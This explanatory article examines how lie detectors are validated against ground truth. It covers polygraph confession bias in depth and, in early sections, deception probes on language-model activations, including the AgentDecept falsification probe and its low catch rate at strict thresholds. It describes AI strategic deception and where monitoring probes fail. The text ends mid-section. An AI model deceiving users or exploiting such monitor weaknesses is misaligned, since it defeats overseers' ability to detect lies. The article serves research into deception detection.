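# Ground truth in validating lie detectors for humans and AI models

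## What it takes to measure a lie detector's accuracy

A lie detector is a procedure for judging whether a speaker is lying, based on some measurement of the speaker. The best known is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes/no questions. Police forces use it in criminal investigations, and US security agencies use it to screen applicants and staff. More recently, AI researchers have built detectors for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of these use the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, so that they might detect lies that the text itself does not reveal.

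To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers have to compare its results with the ground truth, meaning whether the person or model was in fact lying. They can rarely observe the ground truth directly, so they use a criterion, or truth label, which is the evidence a study accepts in its place, such as a confession, a court's verdict or an experimenter's instruction to the subject. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement between the detector and the criterion, and is no more reliable than the criterion. If some labels are wrong, a flawless detector will appear to make mistakes, while a detector that is wrong in the same cases as the labels will appear flawless.

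### What a truth label has to record

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, usually made to mislead. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith is not lying, because they believe it, and neither is an actor on stage, who doesn't expect anyone to take his lines as testimony. Determining whether a statement is a lie therefore requires knowing what the speaker said, believed and intended.

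These facts are usually easy to establish in a theft case. Suppose a cashier tells a detective that she did not take $400 from the till. The interview record shows what she said. If she took the money, she almost certainly remembers it and so knows her denial is false, and she has an obvious reason to deceive the detective. There are exceptions, such as a suspect who was too drunk to remember, but in most cases finding out whether the suspect took the money also shows whether her denial is a lie.

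A false statement from an AI model is not necessarily a lie. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932, when it opened in 1937. Checking the date shows that the sentence is false, but not why the model wrote it. The model may have absorbed the wrong date in training. Its developers may have trained it to give wrong answers whenever a certain cue appears, or the prompt may have set up a story with an unreliable narrator. Or the model may have the right date and be steering the user away from it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind call this last possibility strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples of it that they can label with confidence. Distinguishing it from the other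 explanations requires establishing what the model's beliefs and goals are, which is hard to do, and the question may not even have a definite answer.

### How a police polygraph examination runs

The usual polygraph format is the comparison question test, also called the control question test. It is only partly a physiological measurement. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the research by a committee of scientists, describes the test result as a joint product of an interrogation technique and a measuring technique.

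The examination opens with an interview, which typically lasts 30 minutes to two hours. The examiner explains the procedure, goes over the questions and gathers information to help choose some of them. He may also try to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. The National Research Council describes one common demonstration in which the examinee picks a playing card and then, while connected to the machine, denies having picked each card in turn. Some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the examinee.

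Once the sensors are attached, the examiner asks relevant questions about the crime ("Did you take the money from the till?") and comparison questions about other misdeeds ("Have you ever stolen anything?"). The comparison questions are vague enough that nearly everyone has something to hide, and the examiner's instructions steer even innocent people towards answering no. The theory is that an innocent person will worry more about the comparison questions, where her denial may be false, than about the relevant questions, where she can truthfully deny the accusation. A guilty person is expected to worry more about the relevant questions.

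The examiner then scores the chart, the record of bodily reactions. In a common method, the examiner gives each measure a value from −3 to +3 at each relevant question, with a negative value if that question drew the stronger reaction. The examiner adds up the values and compares the total with preset thresholds to classify the examinee as deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, disputes both halves of the theory. He points out that lying has no bodily reaction of its own, and that innocent people can tell that the question about the accusation matters most, so they may react to it most strongly. Guilty people can inflate their reactions to the comparison questions by curling their toes or biting their tongues. He cites experiments in which half or more of the guilty volunteers beat the test after less than 30 minutes of instruction. Proponents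 answer that ordinary suspects would not work this out for themselves, but in Iacono's view nobody had adequately tested this claim. The theory of the test cannot establish how often either kind of error happens among real suspects, so the error rates have to be measured against a criterion.

When someone fails, the examiner tells her that she seems to be having a problem with the question about the till and asks why. In criminal cases, the police then press for a confession. According to Iacono, when there are several suspects, the police test one after another until someone fails, interrogate that person, and are unlikely to test the rest. The test therefore helps produce the confessions that researchers later use to judge its accuracy.

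### How an AI probe runs

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a typical probing method on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

The researchers took about 200 short factual statements and placed each one in two transcripts as if the model had written it. One transcript began by telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other by telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The statement was the same in both, so each transcript was labeled honest or deceptive according to its instruction. The researchers ran the transcripts through the model and recorded the activations at layer 20 for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the statement. They left out the last five tokens so that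 the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out true, and averaged the activations for the rest into one list of numbers, *a*.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *a*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until transcripts with the deceptive instruction score near 1 and those with the honest instruction score near 0. The probe's user then picks a threshold and treats every transcript that scores above it as deceptive.

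A probe needs truth labels both for training and for testing on new transcripts, whereas human scoring of a polygraph chart needs them only for testing. If the training labels track something other than lying, the probe will learn to detect that instead, and a test set with the same flaw will not reveal the error.

### Reading the accuracy figures

The table below gives invented results for a detector and 200 speakers, on the assumption that someone knows for certain which of them lied.

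| | Detector flags | Detector clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truthful | 15 | 135 | 150 |

In this example, a detector is tested on 50 liars and 150 truth-tellers. Sensitivity is the share of actual liars it flags, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of actual truth-tellers it clears, which is 135 out of 150, or 90%. The base rate is the share of liars among everyone tested, or 25%.

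The probability that a flagged speaker is lying depends on the base rate. In the table, 40 of the 55 flagged speakers lied, or 73%. If an agency applied the same detector to 1,000 employees, 10 of whom were lying, it would flag 8 of the liars and 99 of the 990 truthful employees, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. The percentage of correct verdicts isn't much help either, because the detector would get 90% right, while clearing everyone without a test would get 99% right. This matters for interpreting polygraph research because every study available to the National Research Council had a base rate of guilt far above the very low rates typical of employee screening.

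Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for flagging someone as a liar. A lower threshold catches more liars but also flags more truth-tellers. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller. The Council calls this the accuracy index. For example, if three liars score 9, 6 and 4 and three truth-tellers score 7, 3 and 2, the liar scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

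A test's AUC is usually higher than its percentage of correct verdicts. In the bell-curve model that the National Research Council used, a test with an AUC of 0.90 is right about 82% of the time if its threshold makes the two error rates equal. At strict thresholds, a test with a high AUC can still miss most deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use software tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts labelled as falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. For monitoring millions of ordinary exchanges, the detection rate at 1% false alarms matters much more than the AUC.

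An AUC also applies only to the test set it was measured on. When Natarajan and colleagues tried a single probe on ten collections of transcripts, its AUC was 0.984 on one where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie and 0.374 on another where the prompt put the model under pressure to lie. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe mostly scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception comes in different types that need different probes. That may well be right, but the same AUCs could also result if the labels in the two collections recorded different things.

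### Three demands on a criterion

Measuring a lie detector's accuracy requires a criterion that is independent of the test, is available for all cases or a random sample of them, and measures the lie in question rather than something related to it.

Independence means that the detector's verdict plays no part in deciding the label. In the invented table, the detector catches 40 of the 50 liars, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Suppose 10 of the liars are wrongly labeled truthful. If they are the 10 the detector missed, the study counts 40 liars, all of them caught, and reports a sensitivity of 100%. If they are 10 the detector caught, the study counts 40 liars, 30 of them caught, and reports 75%. Correcting the result therefore requires knowing both how many labels are wrong and whether the labels and the detector tend to be wrong about the same cases.

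Correct labels can still mislead if they exist for only some of the cases. If a researcher learns the truth about a randomly chosen half of the 50 liars, the estimate of sensitivity will still centre on 80%, with a wider margin of error. But the cases in which the truth emerges are rarely a random sample. The National Research Council objected that polygraph field studies generalize from examinees whose guilt or innocence later became known to all examinees, including those for whom it never did. If the resolved cases are also easier to score, the accuracy figure describes easy cases rather than all cases.

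Finally, the labels must mark the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. Testing a detector of strategic deception on models that give wrong answers by reflex shows little about its accuracy, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, the two behaviours may have little in common inside the model. The probe in *AgentDecept* also needs careful interpretation. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts, so whatever the probe detected was present in the text. The probe's output may be a useful sign that an agent has falsified something, but it does not directly measure what Gemini believed.

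It is hard to study lies that have serious consequences and also know who told them. An experimenter who tells volunteers to lie has a correct label for each of them before the test begins, but their lies carry no serious consequences. Police files contain lies that do, but the evidence about who told them is patchy.

The National Research Council's committee collected 217 reports of 194 separate polygraph studies and screened them on six criteria. A study needed "independently determined truth", a procedure documented well enough to repeat, both guilty and innocent examinees, enough data to calculate accuracy, scoring by people who did not know the truth, and, in experiments, proper assignment to the guilty and innocent groups. Only 57 of the 194 studies both met minimal scientific standards and gave usable accuracy data. Honts and colleagues later used broad inclusion criteria in a meta-analysis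 of the comparison question test and concluded that the test can be accurate. They gathered 138 datasets, compared with the 43 on that format from the Council's 57 studies. Pooling more data reduces random error but does not remove any bias that the studies share.

Even the Council's strict screen was looser about how studies established the truth than its wording suggests. The National Research Council explains that a study passed if an experiment had fixed who was guilty, or if the researchers relied on a confession, a legal verdict, or a panel that reviewed the case without knowing the polygraph result. Only the panel had to be blind to the result, so a confession counted even if the examiner had just told the suspect that she had failed. Of the 59 datasets from the 57 studies, 52 came from laboratories and seven from the field. The National Research Council conceded that the truth was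 not determined independently of polygraph performance in any of the seven field datasets.

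## How confessions select the cases that make the polygraph look right

Researchers who study the polygraph in real investigations usually search police files for cases where someone confessed. Under this confession criterion, an examinee counts as guilty if she confessed and as innocent if someone else confessed to the same crime. But people who fail the test are much more likely to be interrogated, and so to confess, than people who pass. Even if every confession is true, the cases that reach the study will mostly be ones where the test was right. This is a form of verification bias, which arises when the result of the test being evaluated affects the chance that the truth of a case is established.

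### Which examinees get into the study

Consider four cashiers, each of whom is a suspect, along with some colleagues, in a different theft.

Suppose Anna stole some money and fails a polygraph test about the theft. The examiner tells her she failed, and the police press her to confess. If she confesses, the researcher includes her chart in the study as a case where the test caught a guilty person. If she doesn't confess and no other proof turns up, the researcher leaves her out.

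Beth also stole the money, but she passes the test. Examiners normally interrogate only the people who fail, according to *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* by Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, who all worked on polygraph testing for the US Defense Department or the FBI. Nobody presses Beth, so she probably never confesses, and the test's error goes undetected.

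Carol is innocent and fails the polygraph. The police interrogate her, but she has nothing to admit. The error will be discovered only if the real thief confesses, which is less likely now that the police suspect Carol.

Dana is innocent and passes the polygraph. The police then test a colleague, who fails and confesses. His confession also clears Dana, so her chart enters the study as a case where the test correctly cleared an innocent person.

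The study can easily include Anna and Dana, but not Beth and Carol, the two people the test got wrong. The same filter affects what examiners learn from their own work. Krapohl and colleagues quote Iacono's 1991 remark that the typical examiner will build up "a personal record of almost unblemished accuracy". Ruscio (2005), in *Exploring Controversies in the Art and Science of Polygraph Testing*, mentions an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and that nobody had ever shown him to be wrong.

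Ruscio also describes real cases of 552 criminal suspects that Murray published in 1989. The police pressed for confessions only from suspects who failed the polygraph.

| | Failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Confessed | 104 | 0 |
| Cleared by someone else's confession | 3 | 18 |
| Truth unknown | 132 | 295 |
| Total | 239 | 313 |

Murray reported an accuracy of 99.4%. As Ruscio points out, this figure counts as errors only the three suspects who failed and were later cleared, so it assumes that the test was right about all 427 suspects whose guilt or innocence nobody had established. Leaving those suspects out doesn't solve the problem. The test was right about 122 of the remaining 125, or 98%, and caught all 104 known guilty suspects. But the table would look exactly the same if all 132 unresolved suspects who failed were guilty, along with 100 of the 295 unresolved suspects who passed.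 The test would then have caught only 236 of 336 guilty suspects, or 70%.

### How large the bias can be

Let *s* be the test's true sensitivity. Out of *N* guilty suspects, *sN* fail and (1 − *s*)*N* pass. Suppose that those who fail confess at a rate *f*, and those who pass confess at a rate *p*. The files will then contain *sfN* confessions from people who failed and (1 − *s*)*pN* from people who passed. A researcher who counts only the confessors will find that the share who failed is

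measured sensitivity = *sf* / (*sf* + (1 − *s*)*p*).

The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. If 30% of those who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass, there are 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. The true sensitivity is 67%, but a study of the 70 confessors would put it at 60/70, or 86%. If the true sensitivity were 80%, there would be 72 confessions from people who failed and 6 from people who passed, and the study would report 92%.

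The formula is easier to interpret as odds. In the Council's first case, two guilty suspects fail for every one who passes. Those who fail are three times as likely to confess, so among confessors, six failed for every one who passed. The bias therefore depends only on the ratio of *f* to *p*, not on how common confessions are. In the US Army criminal cases that Krapohl and colleagues drew on, examiners ran 3,349 tests, found deception in 2,010 of them and recorded 1,146 confessions. Even a confession rate this high would cause no bias if guilty people who passed confessed as often as guilty people who failed.

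| True sensitivity | Measured if *f* = *p* | Measured if *f* = 3*p* | Measured if *f* = 10*p* | Measured if *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% | 100% |
| 67% | 67% | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

As the ratio grows, the measured figures rise and move closer together. With a tenfold difference in confession rates, the measured figures for a test that catches 50% of the guilty and one that catches 90% differ by only eight percentage points, or about four people in a study of 50 confessors. If nobody who passes confesses, every test gets a perfect score.

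The same reasoning applies to innocent people. Suppose the true specificity is *t*, and other people's confessions clear a fraction *g* of the innocent examinees who passed and a fraction *h* of those who failed. The measured specificity is then *tg* / (*tg* + (1 − *t*)*h*). When the police stop looking for other culprits after someone fails, *h* is smaller than *g* and the study overstates specificity.

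The Council chose its confession rates to illustrate the problem, so 86% and 92% are not estimates of what happened in any real study. Estimating the real bias would require knowing when each confession came and what prompted it. The Council found that field studies generally did not report whether examinees confessed during the examination or as a direct result of failing it, or how much a failed test had redirected the investigation.

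### A coin flip with a perfect record

Iacono's 1991 thought experiment takes the argument to its extreme. Charles Honts, a psychologist who defends the comparison question test, and Steven Thurber reprint and reject it in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019).

Iacono imagines 800 crimes with two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent. The police use a polygraph test that is no better than a coin flip, so half of the guilty and half of the innocent fail. They test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases. If the first suspect fails, they don't test the second. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess, and nobody else does.

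| First test | What happens next | Guilty who confess | Innocent people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect fails (200 cases) | Testing stops and 40 suspects confess | 40 | 0 |
| Guilty suspect passes (200 cases) | Police test the innocent suspect, and nobody confesses | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent suspect fails (200 cases) | Testing stops, and nobody confesses | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent suspect passes (200 cases) | Police test the guilty suspect, 100 fail and 20 of them confess | 20 | 20 |

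The confessions in the top row also show that the other suspect was innocent, but there is no chart to study for that suspect, who never took a test. A researcher who collects the confession cases will find charts from 60 guilty people who all failed and 20 innocent people who all passed. The test appears to be 100% accurate in these cases, even though 600 of the 1,200 tests the police ran were wrong.

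### Why blind rescoring leaves the bias in place

Field researchers usually have a second examiner rescore the charts without knowing the case or the original verdict. This keeps knowledge of the case from swaying the second examiner, but it doesn't change which charts are in the sample, because the first verdict had already helped determine who confessed.

Two trained scorers also tend to read a chart the same way. Iacono reports that when researchers rescored 267 charts blind, the reliability between their scores and those of the original police examiners was 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Suppose a blind scorer in the thought experiment agreed with the original examiner on 76 of the 80 charts. The study would report 95% accuracy, although that figure would measure only how often the two scorers agreed.

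Scorers could agree this well about a test that is no better than a coin flip, because agreement only requires that the chart contain a clear pattern. Some people might react strongly to any accusation, true or false, and both scorers would see the reaction and call it deception.

To remove the bias, researchers would have to stop the test result from influencing who confesses. Krapohl and colleagues describe psychologist David Lykken's proposal for doing this. The FBI would run its polygraph tests as usual but set the results aside and not interrogate anyone because of them. Later, a panel would try to establish the truth from all the available evidence, and researchers would compare its findings with blind scores of the charts. Krapohl and colleagues considered this impractical because the FBI was unlikely to ignore one of its own tools while serious crimes remained unsolved.

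### Which assumptions the thought experiment needs

Honts and Thurber argue that Iacono picked assumptions that would lead to the conclusion he wanted. They object that many real cases have only one suspect, or more than two. They say that if the first suspect fails but does not confess, police will usually test the others, and that in their experience it is common to test everyone. They call it "preposterous" to assume that the polygraph is the only source of information about guilt, since police also find physical evidence and obtain confessions in other ways. They add that guilty people who pass sometimes confess later, and that the 20% confession rate is arbitrary. In one US Defense Department programme, more than 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions.

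Krapohl and colleagues also dispute the stopping rule. They write that in the United States, investigators, managers and prosecutors usually decide whom to test, and stop testing when they think they have identified everyone involved in the crime.

These are fair criticisms of the thought experiment as a description of police work, but its conclusion may not depend on the unrealistic parts. We can test this by changing one assumption at a time and repeating the count. The true sensitivity and specificity are 50% in every row below.

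| Change to Iacono's assumptions | Guilty in sample (failed / passed) | Innocent in sample (passed / failed) | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 90% of the guilty who fail confess | 270 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Police test the guilty suspect first in 80% of cases | 72 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Testing stops at a confession, not at a failed test | 80 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 100% | 50% |
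| 5% of the guilty who pass confess later | 60 / 15 | 30 / 5 | 80% | 86% |
| Other evidence solves a random tenth of cases | 84 / 30 | 48 / 30 | 74% | 62% |

The confession rate changes the size of the sample, and the order of testing changes its mix of guilty and innocent people, but neither affects the measured accuracy. The number of suspects doesn't matter much either. If there are ten suspects and one thief, and testing stops at the first failure, everyone tested before a thief who confesses must have passed, so the sample still contains no errors. With a single suspect, the measured sensitivity is still 100%, but the sample contains no innocent people because no one else can confess and clear an innocent suspect. The number of culprits matters more, because if two people committed the crime together and one passed the test, the other might fail, confess and name her, which would add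 an error to the sample.

Honts and Thurber's objection to the stopping rule holds for specificity but not for sensitivity. Suppose the police keep testing until someone confesses, as Honts and Thurber describe. Some innocent people who failed will then get into the sample when the real culprit fails and confesses, so the measured specificity drops to its true value of 50%. But the measured sensitivity stays at 100%, because guilty people who passed still don't confess. Honts and Thurber note that Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar dropped the stopping rule from the simplified versions in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019).

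The perfect score for sensitivity depends on the assumptions that guilty people who pass never confess and that no other evidence emerges. If either assumption is relaxed, the measured figures fall but stay well above 50%. In the last row, a study restricted to cases solved by other evidence would correctly measure both rates at 50%, but only on the assumption that this evidence turns up regardless of the test result. If the police stop searching once someone fails, physical evidence will have the same bias as confessions. Field data are needed to show how much independent evidence real police files contain and whether it leads to a different estimate of the test's accuracy.

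Honts and Thurber also object to treating the test as a coin flip, because they know of no study in which the comparison question test performed at chance. But Iacono's argument does not require this. Under his assumptions, a test that was right 60% or 90% of the time would also get a perfect score in the confession sample. The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that a high score in a confession study distinguishes a good test from a poor one, but no reason to think that the polygraph performs at chance.

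Honts and Thurber cite a review of 215 exonerations that involved polygraph tests as evidence that the test does better than chance. In 23 of these cases, the innocent suspect had failed a test before trial, and in 44 the suspect had passed. A test that performed at chance should have produced about equal numbers, or perhaps more failures, since failing exposes an innocent person to interrogation and possibly a false confession. The larger number of passes is some evidence that the test beats chance, but the sample has its own selection problem, because lawyers seeking to free a client have more reason to mention a test he passed than one he failed. Even without correcting for this, 44 passes out of 67 is a specificity of 66%, well below the accuracy of about 90% that proponents claim, according to Krapohl and colleagues.

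Honts and Thurber also argue that if confessions inflated the results of field studies, those studies should report much higher accuracy than laboratory studies, where experimenters know who is lying. Reviews have not found such a gap. But this would rule out inflation only if the test worked equally well in both settings. Iacono argues that guilty volunteers are easier to catch than real suspects, because they take the test soon after the mock crime and have little incentive to learn how to beat it. If so, field and laboratory studies could report similar accuracy even if confessions inflated the field results.

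### When the confession is false

Every label in the samples so far has been correct, and the bias has come entirely from which cases had labels. Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when the test result influences the label, or when knowledge of the case influences the test result.

A false confession labels an innocent person as guilty. Suppose an innocent suspect fails the test and the police tell her that the test shows she lied. If she then confesses, the researcher records her as a guilty person whom the test correctly identified. Honts and Thurber cite a review by psychologists that found that a wrongly failed or misrepresented polygraph test puts innocent people at greater risk of confessing. Ruscio adds that some examinees have trusted the polygraph so much that they came to doubt their own memories.

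Honts and Thurber also object that Iacono's thought experiment assumes innocent suspects never confess. Allowing for false confessions makes the problem worse. In his example, innocent suspects failed 300 of the 1,200 tests. If 5% of them confessed, the sample would gain 15 people who had failed the test and were labelled guilty. In five of those cases, the real culprit had already taken the test and passed, so the false confession would clear him and add him to the sample as an innocent person who passed. The sample would now have 100 charts, and every verdict would still match its label, but 20 of the labels would be wrong.

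Nobody knows how often false confessions occur in polygraph studies. Honts, Forrest and Stepanescu, in another issue of the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), cite figures showing false confessions or admissions in about a quarter of DNA exonerations. They also cite a survey of more than 10,000 students in Iceland, in which 12% of those who said the police had interrogated them said they had made a false confession. Neither figure gives a rate for polygraph examinees, because exonerations are highly unusual cases and the survey relied on the students' own accounts. The US Army files that Krapohl and colleagues used contained 1,146 confessions and no reports of false ones. That is mildly reassuring, but a false confession may go unreported for years if it closes the case.

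Experienced polygraph examiners may not reliably spot false confessions and discard them. Honts, Forrest and Stepanescu showed 83 practising examiners videos of eight confessions by incarcerated juveniles, four true and four false. The examiners correctly identified 61.8% of the true confessions but also believed 52% of the false ones. Overall, 54.7% of their judgments were right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

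A filter this weak would only slightly reduce the share of false confessions in a sample. If examiners with these success rates screened 600 true confessions and 150 false ones, the same proportions as in the example above, they would keep about 371 true confessions and 78 false ones. The share of false confessions would fall from 20% to about 17%, and the examiners would discard 229 true confessions.

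Research with adults has had similar results. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, played college students and police investigators true confessions by prison inmates and false ones the inmates had made up for the study. The students were generally more accurate, but the police were more confident. Participants in both experiments had only a recording to judge by, whereas detectives can also check whether a suspect knew details that only the culprit would know, or led them to the stolen property. Krapohl and colleagues accepted only confessions that the suspect had not retracted, which should remove some false confessions, but not those of innocent people who gave up protesting.

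### When the examiner expects a result

Contamination can also affect the test result. Before a police polygraph test, the examiner usually reads the case file, talks to the investigator and interviews the suspect, so he may already have an opinion about whether she is guilty.

Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar studied the effect of such opinions in a 1994 paper, which the American Polygraph Association (1998) later reprinted. They gave ten Israeli police examiners charts from 14 real cases, all of which experienced scorers had found inconclusive. They told each examiner that the suspect had later confessed for half of the charts, and that someone else had confessed for the other half. They swapped the two halves between examiners, so that each chart was paired with both stories.

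On 13 of the 14 charts, the average score was more favourable to the suspect when the examiners believed that someone else had confessed than when they believed that the suspect had. They classified the suspect as truthful in 15 of 70 readings in the first condition and 6 of 70 in the second. Most readings were still inconclusive, and the examiners judged the suspect deceptive in only three readings in the second condition. The effect on the numerical scores was statistically significant for both experienced and less experienced examiners.

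In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 charts that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. This time the stories made no significant difference. Examiners classified the clearly truthful charts as truthful in 28 of 30 readings when they expected innocence and in 29 of 30 when they expected guilt. Expectations therefore seem to matter most when the chart is ambiguous, at least when the examiner is only reading an existing chart.

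Neither experiment tested whether expectations affect how an examiner runs the test. An examiner who suspects someone might ask the relevant questions more pointedly or put less emphasis on the comparison questions. Ruscio describes a demonstration that the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast in 1986. Three polygraph firms each sent an examiner to investigate the theft of a camera from a magazine's office, but no theft had taken place. The programme-makers hinted to each examiner that one of four employees might have done it, and named a different employee each time. Each examiner concluded that the employee he had heard about was lying and cleared the others. If each examiner had picked an employee at random, the chance of all three following the hint would have been 1 in 64. The demonstration was small and uncontrolled, but the examiners conducted whole examinations.

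Elaad, Ginton and Ben-Shakhar acknowledge that contamination does not necessarily make the verdicts less accurate, because the outside information may be good. If detectives suspect the right person 80% of the time and examiners follow their lead, the polygraph could appear about 80% accurate in a study of those verdicts even if the bodily measurements added nothing.

Blind rescoring can correct for the examiner's expectations if they affected how he read the chart, but not if they affected how he asked the questions. If a pointed question makes an innocent suspect's heart race, the chart records the reaction, and a blind scorer or a computer will find it too. The National Research Council raised this possibility about field studies in general, since examiners in the field normally know something about the person before the test.

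## What field studies found when they looked beyond confessions

If confessions inflate the polygraph's measured accuracy, guilty people in police files who confessed should have more clearly deceptive charts than those who did not. Measured accuracy should also fall when researchers establish the truth from evidence independent of the test. Researchers have looked for both effects since the 1970s, with conflicting results. Most of their comparisons also leave out the guilty suspects who passed the test and were never caught, who matter most to the argument.

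### Charts from people who failed but did not confess

Horvath, in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Police Polygraphic ("Lie Detector") Examiners' Judgments*, drew a stratified random sample of charts from 112 people in one police agency's files. The sample had equal numbers of deceptive and truthful cases, some verified by a confession and some unverified. Ten police examiners scored the charts blind, and their decisions did not differ between verified and unverified cases. Krapohl and colleagues, summarising Horvath's 1977 article, say he was the first to study whether confession cases are easier to score. Horvath interpreted his results cautiously and recommended more research.

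Nobody knew who had lied in the unverified cases, so "deceptive" can only have meant that the person failed the original test. Horvath was therefore comparing people like Anna, the guilty cashier who failed and confessed, with people who failed and did not confess. He would have counted someone like Beth, who stole the money and passed, as an unverified truthful case. A blind scorer who also judged her chart truthful would have seemed right.

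Raskin, Kircher and colleagues (1988), in *A Study of the Validity of Polygraph Examinations in Criminal Investigation*, also object that Horvath's sample included victims and witnesses as well as suspects. In a later reanalysis, all but one of the truthful people whom the scorers wrongly called deceptive were victims or witnesses.

Raskin and colleagues used US Secret Service files and counted a case as confirmed only if someone had confessed and physical evidence supported the confession. For example, agents might have recovered the counterfeit notes or printing plates that the suspect described. Of the 76 confirmed suspects in the final sample, 26 had told the truth on every confirmed question about the crime, 37 had lied on every one, and 13 had told the truth on some and lied on others. The researchers added 20 unconfirmed suspects, and seven scorers then read the charts blind.

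The demand for physical evidence protects against false confessions. It does little about selection, because a case still needed a confession to get in.

To test whether confessors had unusually clear charts, Raskin and colleagues compared the blind scores on questions where scorers had reached a definite verdict. Scores for deceptive verdicts averaged −6.0 when a confession had confirmed the verdict and −4.9 when it was unconfirmed, so the confirmed scores were about 20% more extreme. Scores for truthful verdicts hardly differed, at 5.9 and 5.7. The pattern had a p-value of 0.051, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 20. Raskin and colleagues say the result "approached significance", while Krapohl and colleagues call it significant but trivial.

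Both teams dismiss the gap because −4.9 is 63% beyond the −3 needed for a deceptive verdict. But the comparison only included scores of −3 or beyond, so the average had to be at least that low. It also left out every chart that the scorers found inconclusive, and a difference between confessors and others would be easiest to see in weak charts. The 20% gap is small, but it is in the direction that critics of the confession criterion predicted.

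Even if the gap were zero, the main source of bias would still be untested, because guilty people who passed the test, like Beth, are largely missing from both groups.

### Culprits who name their partners

Raskin and colleagues dealt better with the problem of people missing from the sample. Most of their guilty suspects came from cases with several suspects, usually more than one of whom had lied. If one liar confessed and incriminated the others, a liar who had passed the test could enter the sample. All the truthful suspects also came from cases with several suspects, so an innocent person who had failed could enter the sample once the real culprit confessed.

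An example shows how much this helps. Suppose two people commit each of 100 thefts, the police test all 200 culprits, and the test catches 80% of them. Half of those who fail then confess and name their partner. If the partners' results are independent, 112 of the 160 culprits who failed will enter the study, along with 16 of the 40 who passed. The estimated sensitivity will be 112/128, or 88%. That is still above the true 80%, but much closer to it than the 100% the study would have found if nobody had named a partner.

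Raskin and colleagues do not say how many guilty suspects entered their sample because a partner named them, so it is hard to know how well the safeguard worked. For innocent suspects, the safeguard depends on the police continuing to look for the culprit after an innocent person fails the test.

### The Vancouver cases

In 1991, Patrick and Iacono published a study of police polygraph cases from Vancouver that relied more on evidence from outside the polygraph room. They started with 402 cases and searched the files for what the police had learned later. Krapohl and colleagues report that only 89 suspects met the study's standard of "maximum certainty", 52 of them guilty and 37 innocent. Excluding inconclusive results, blind scorers correctly classified 98% of the guilty suspects and 55% of the innocent ones.

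These two figures rest on very different evidence. Patrick and Iacono had independent verification for 65% of the innocent suspects (24 people) but only 2% of the guilty ones (one person). The 98% figure therefore rests almost entirely on confessions and has the same problems as other confession-based figures.

Iacono explains that guilt was so hard to verify because the police generally stopped investigating once a suspect failed the test, even if he had not confessed, so no new evidence came to light. When the results did not point strongly to guilt, the police kept investigating and sometimes found a culprit who had never taken a polygraph test, and whose confession cleared the suspects who had taken one. Iacono concludes that the study gives no usable estimate of accuracy for guilty suspects.

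In the same 2001 article, Iacono puts accuracy for the innocent at 57%, not 55%, without explaining the difference. He says the figure comes from suspects cleared by later confessions, independently of any polygraph result, so he may have left out innocent suspects who lacked that kind of verification. The discrepancy makes little practical difference because, with at most 37 people in the group, the margin of error is at least 16 percentage points either way.

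The true figure could well be lower than 55%. Police were likely to stop investigating once an innocent suspect failed the test badly, which would have kept him out of the study. Krapohl and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading: the Vancouver police set their decision rules to avoid clearing any guilty person and accepted that some innocent people would remain suspects. This does not fit the original examiners' verdicts very well, since they were right about 90% of the same innocent group.

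### The man who sold the ring

Honts thinks that some results in the Vancouver study were wrongly counted as errors. In his main example, an examiner asked a suspect, "Did you steal the diamond ring?" The man said no and failed the test. When the examiner confronted him, he said that his brother had stolen the ring and that he had only sold it.

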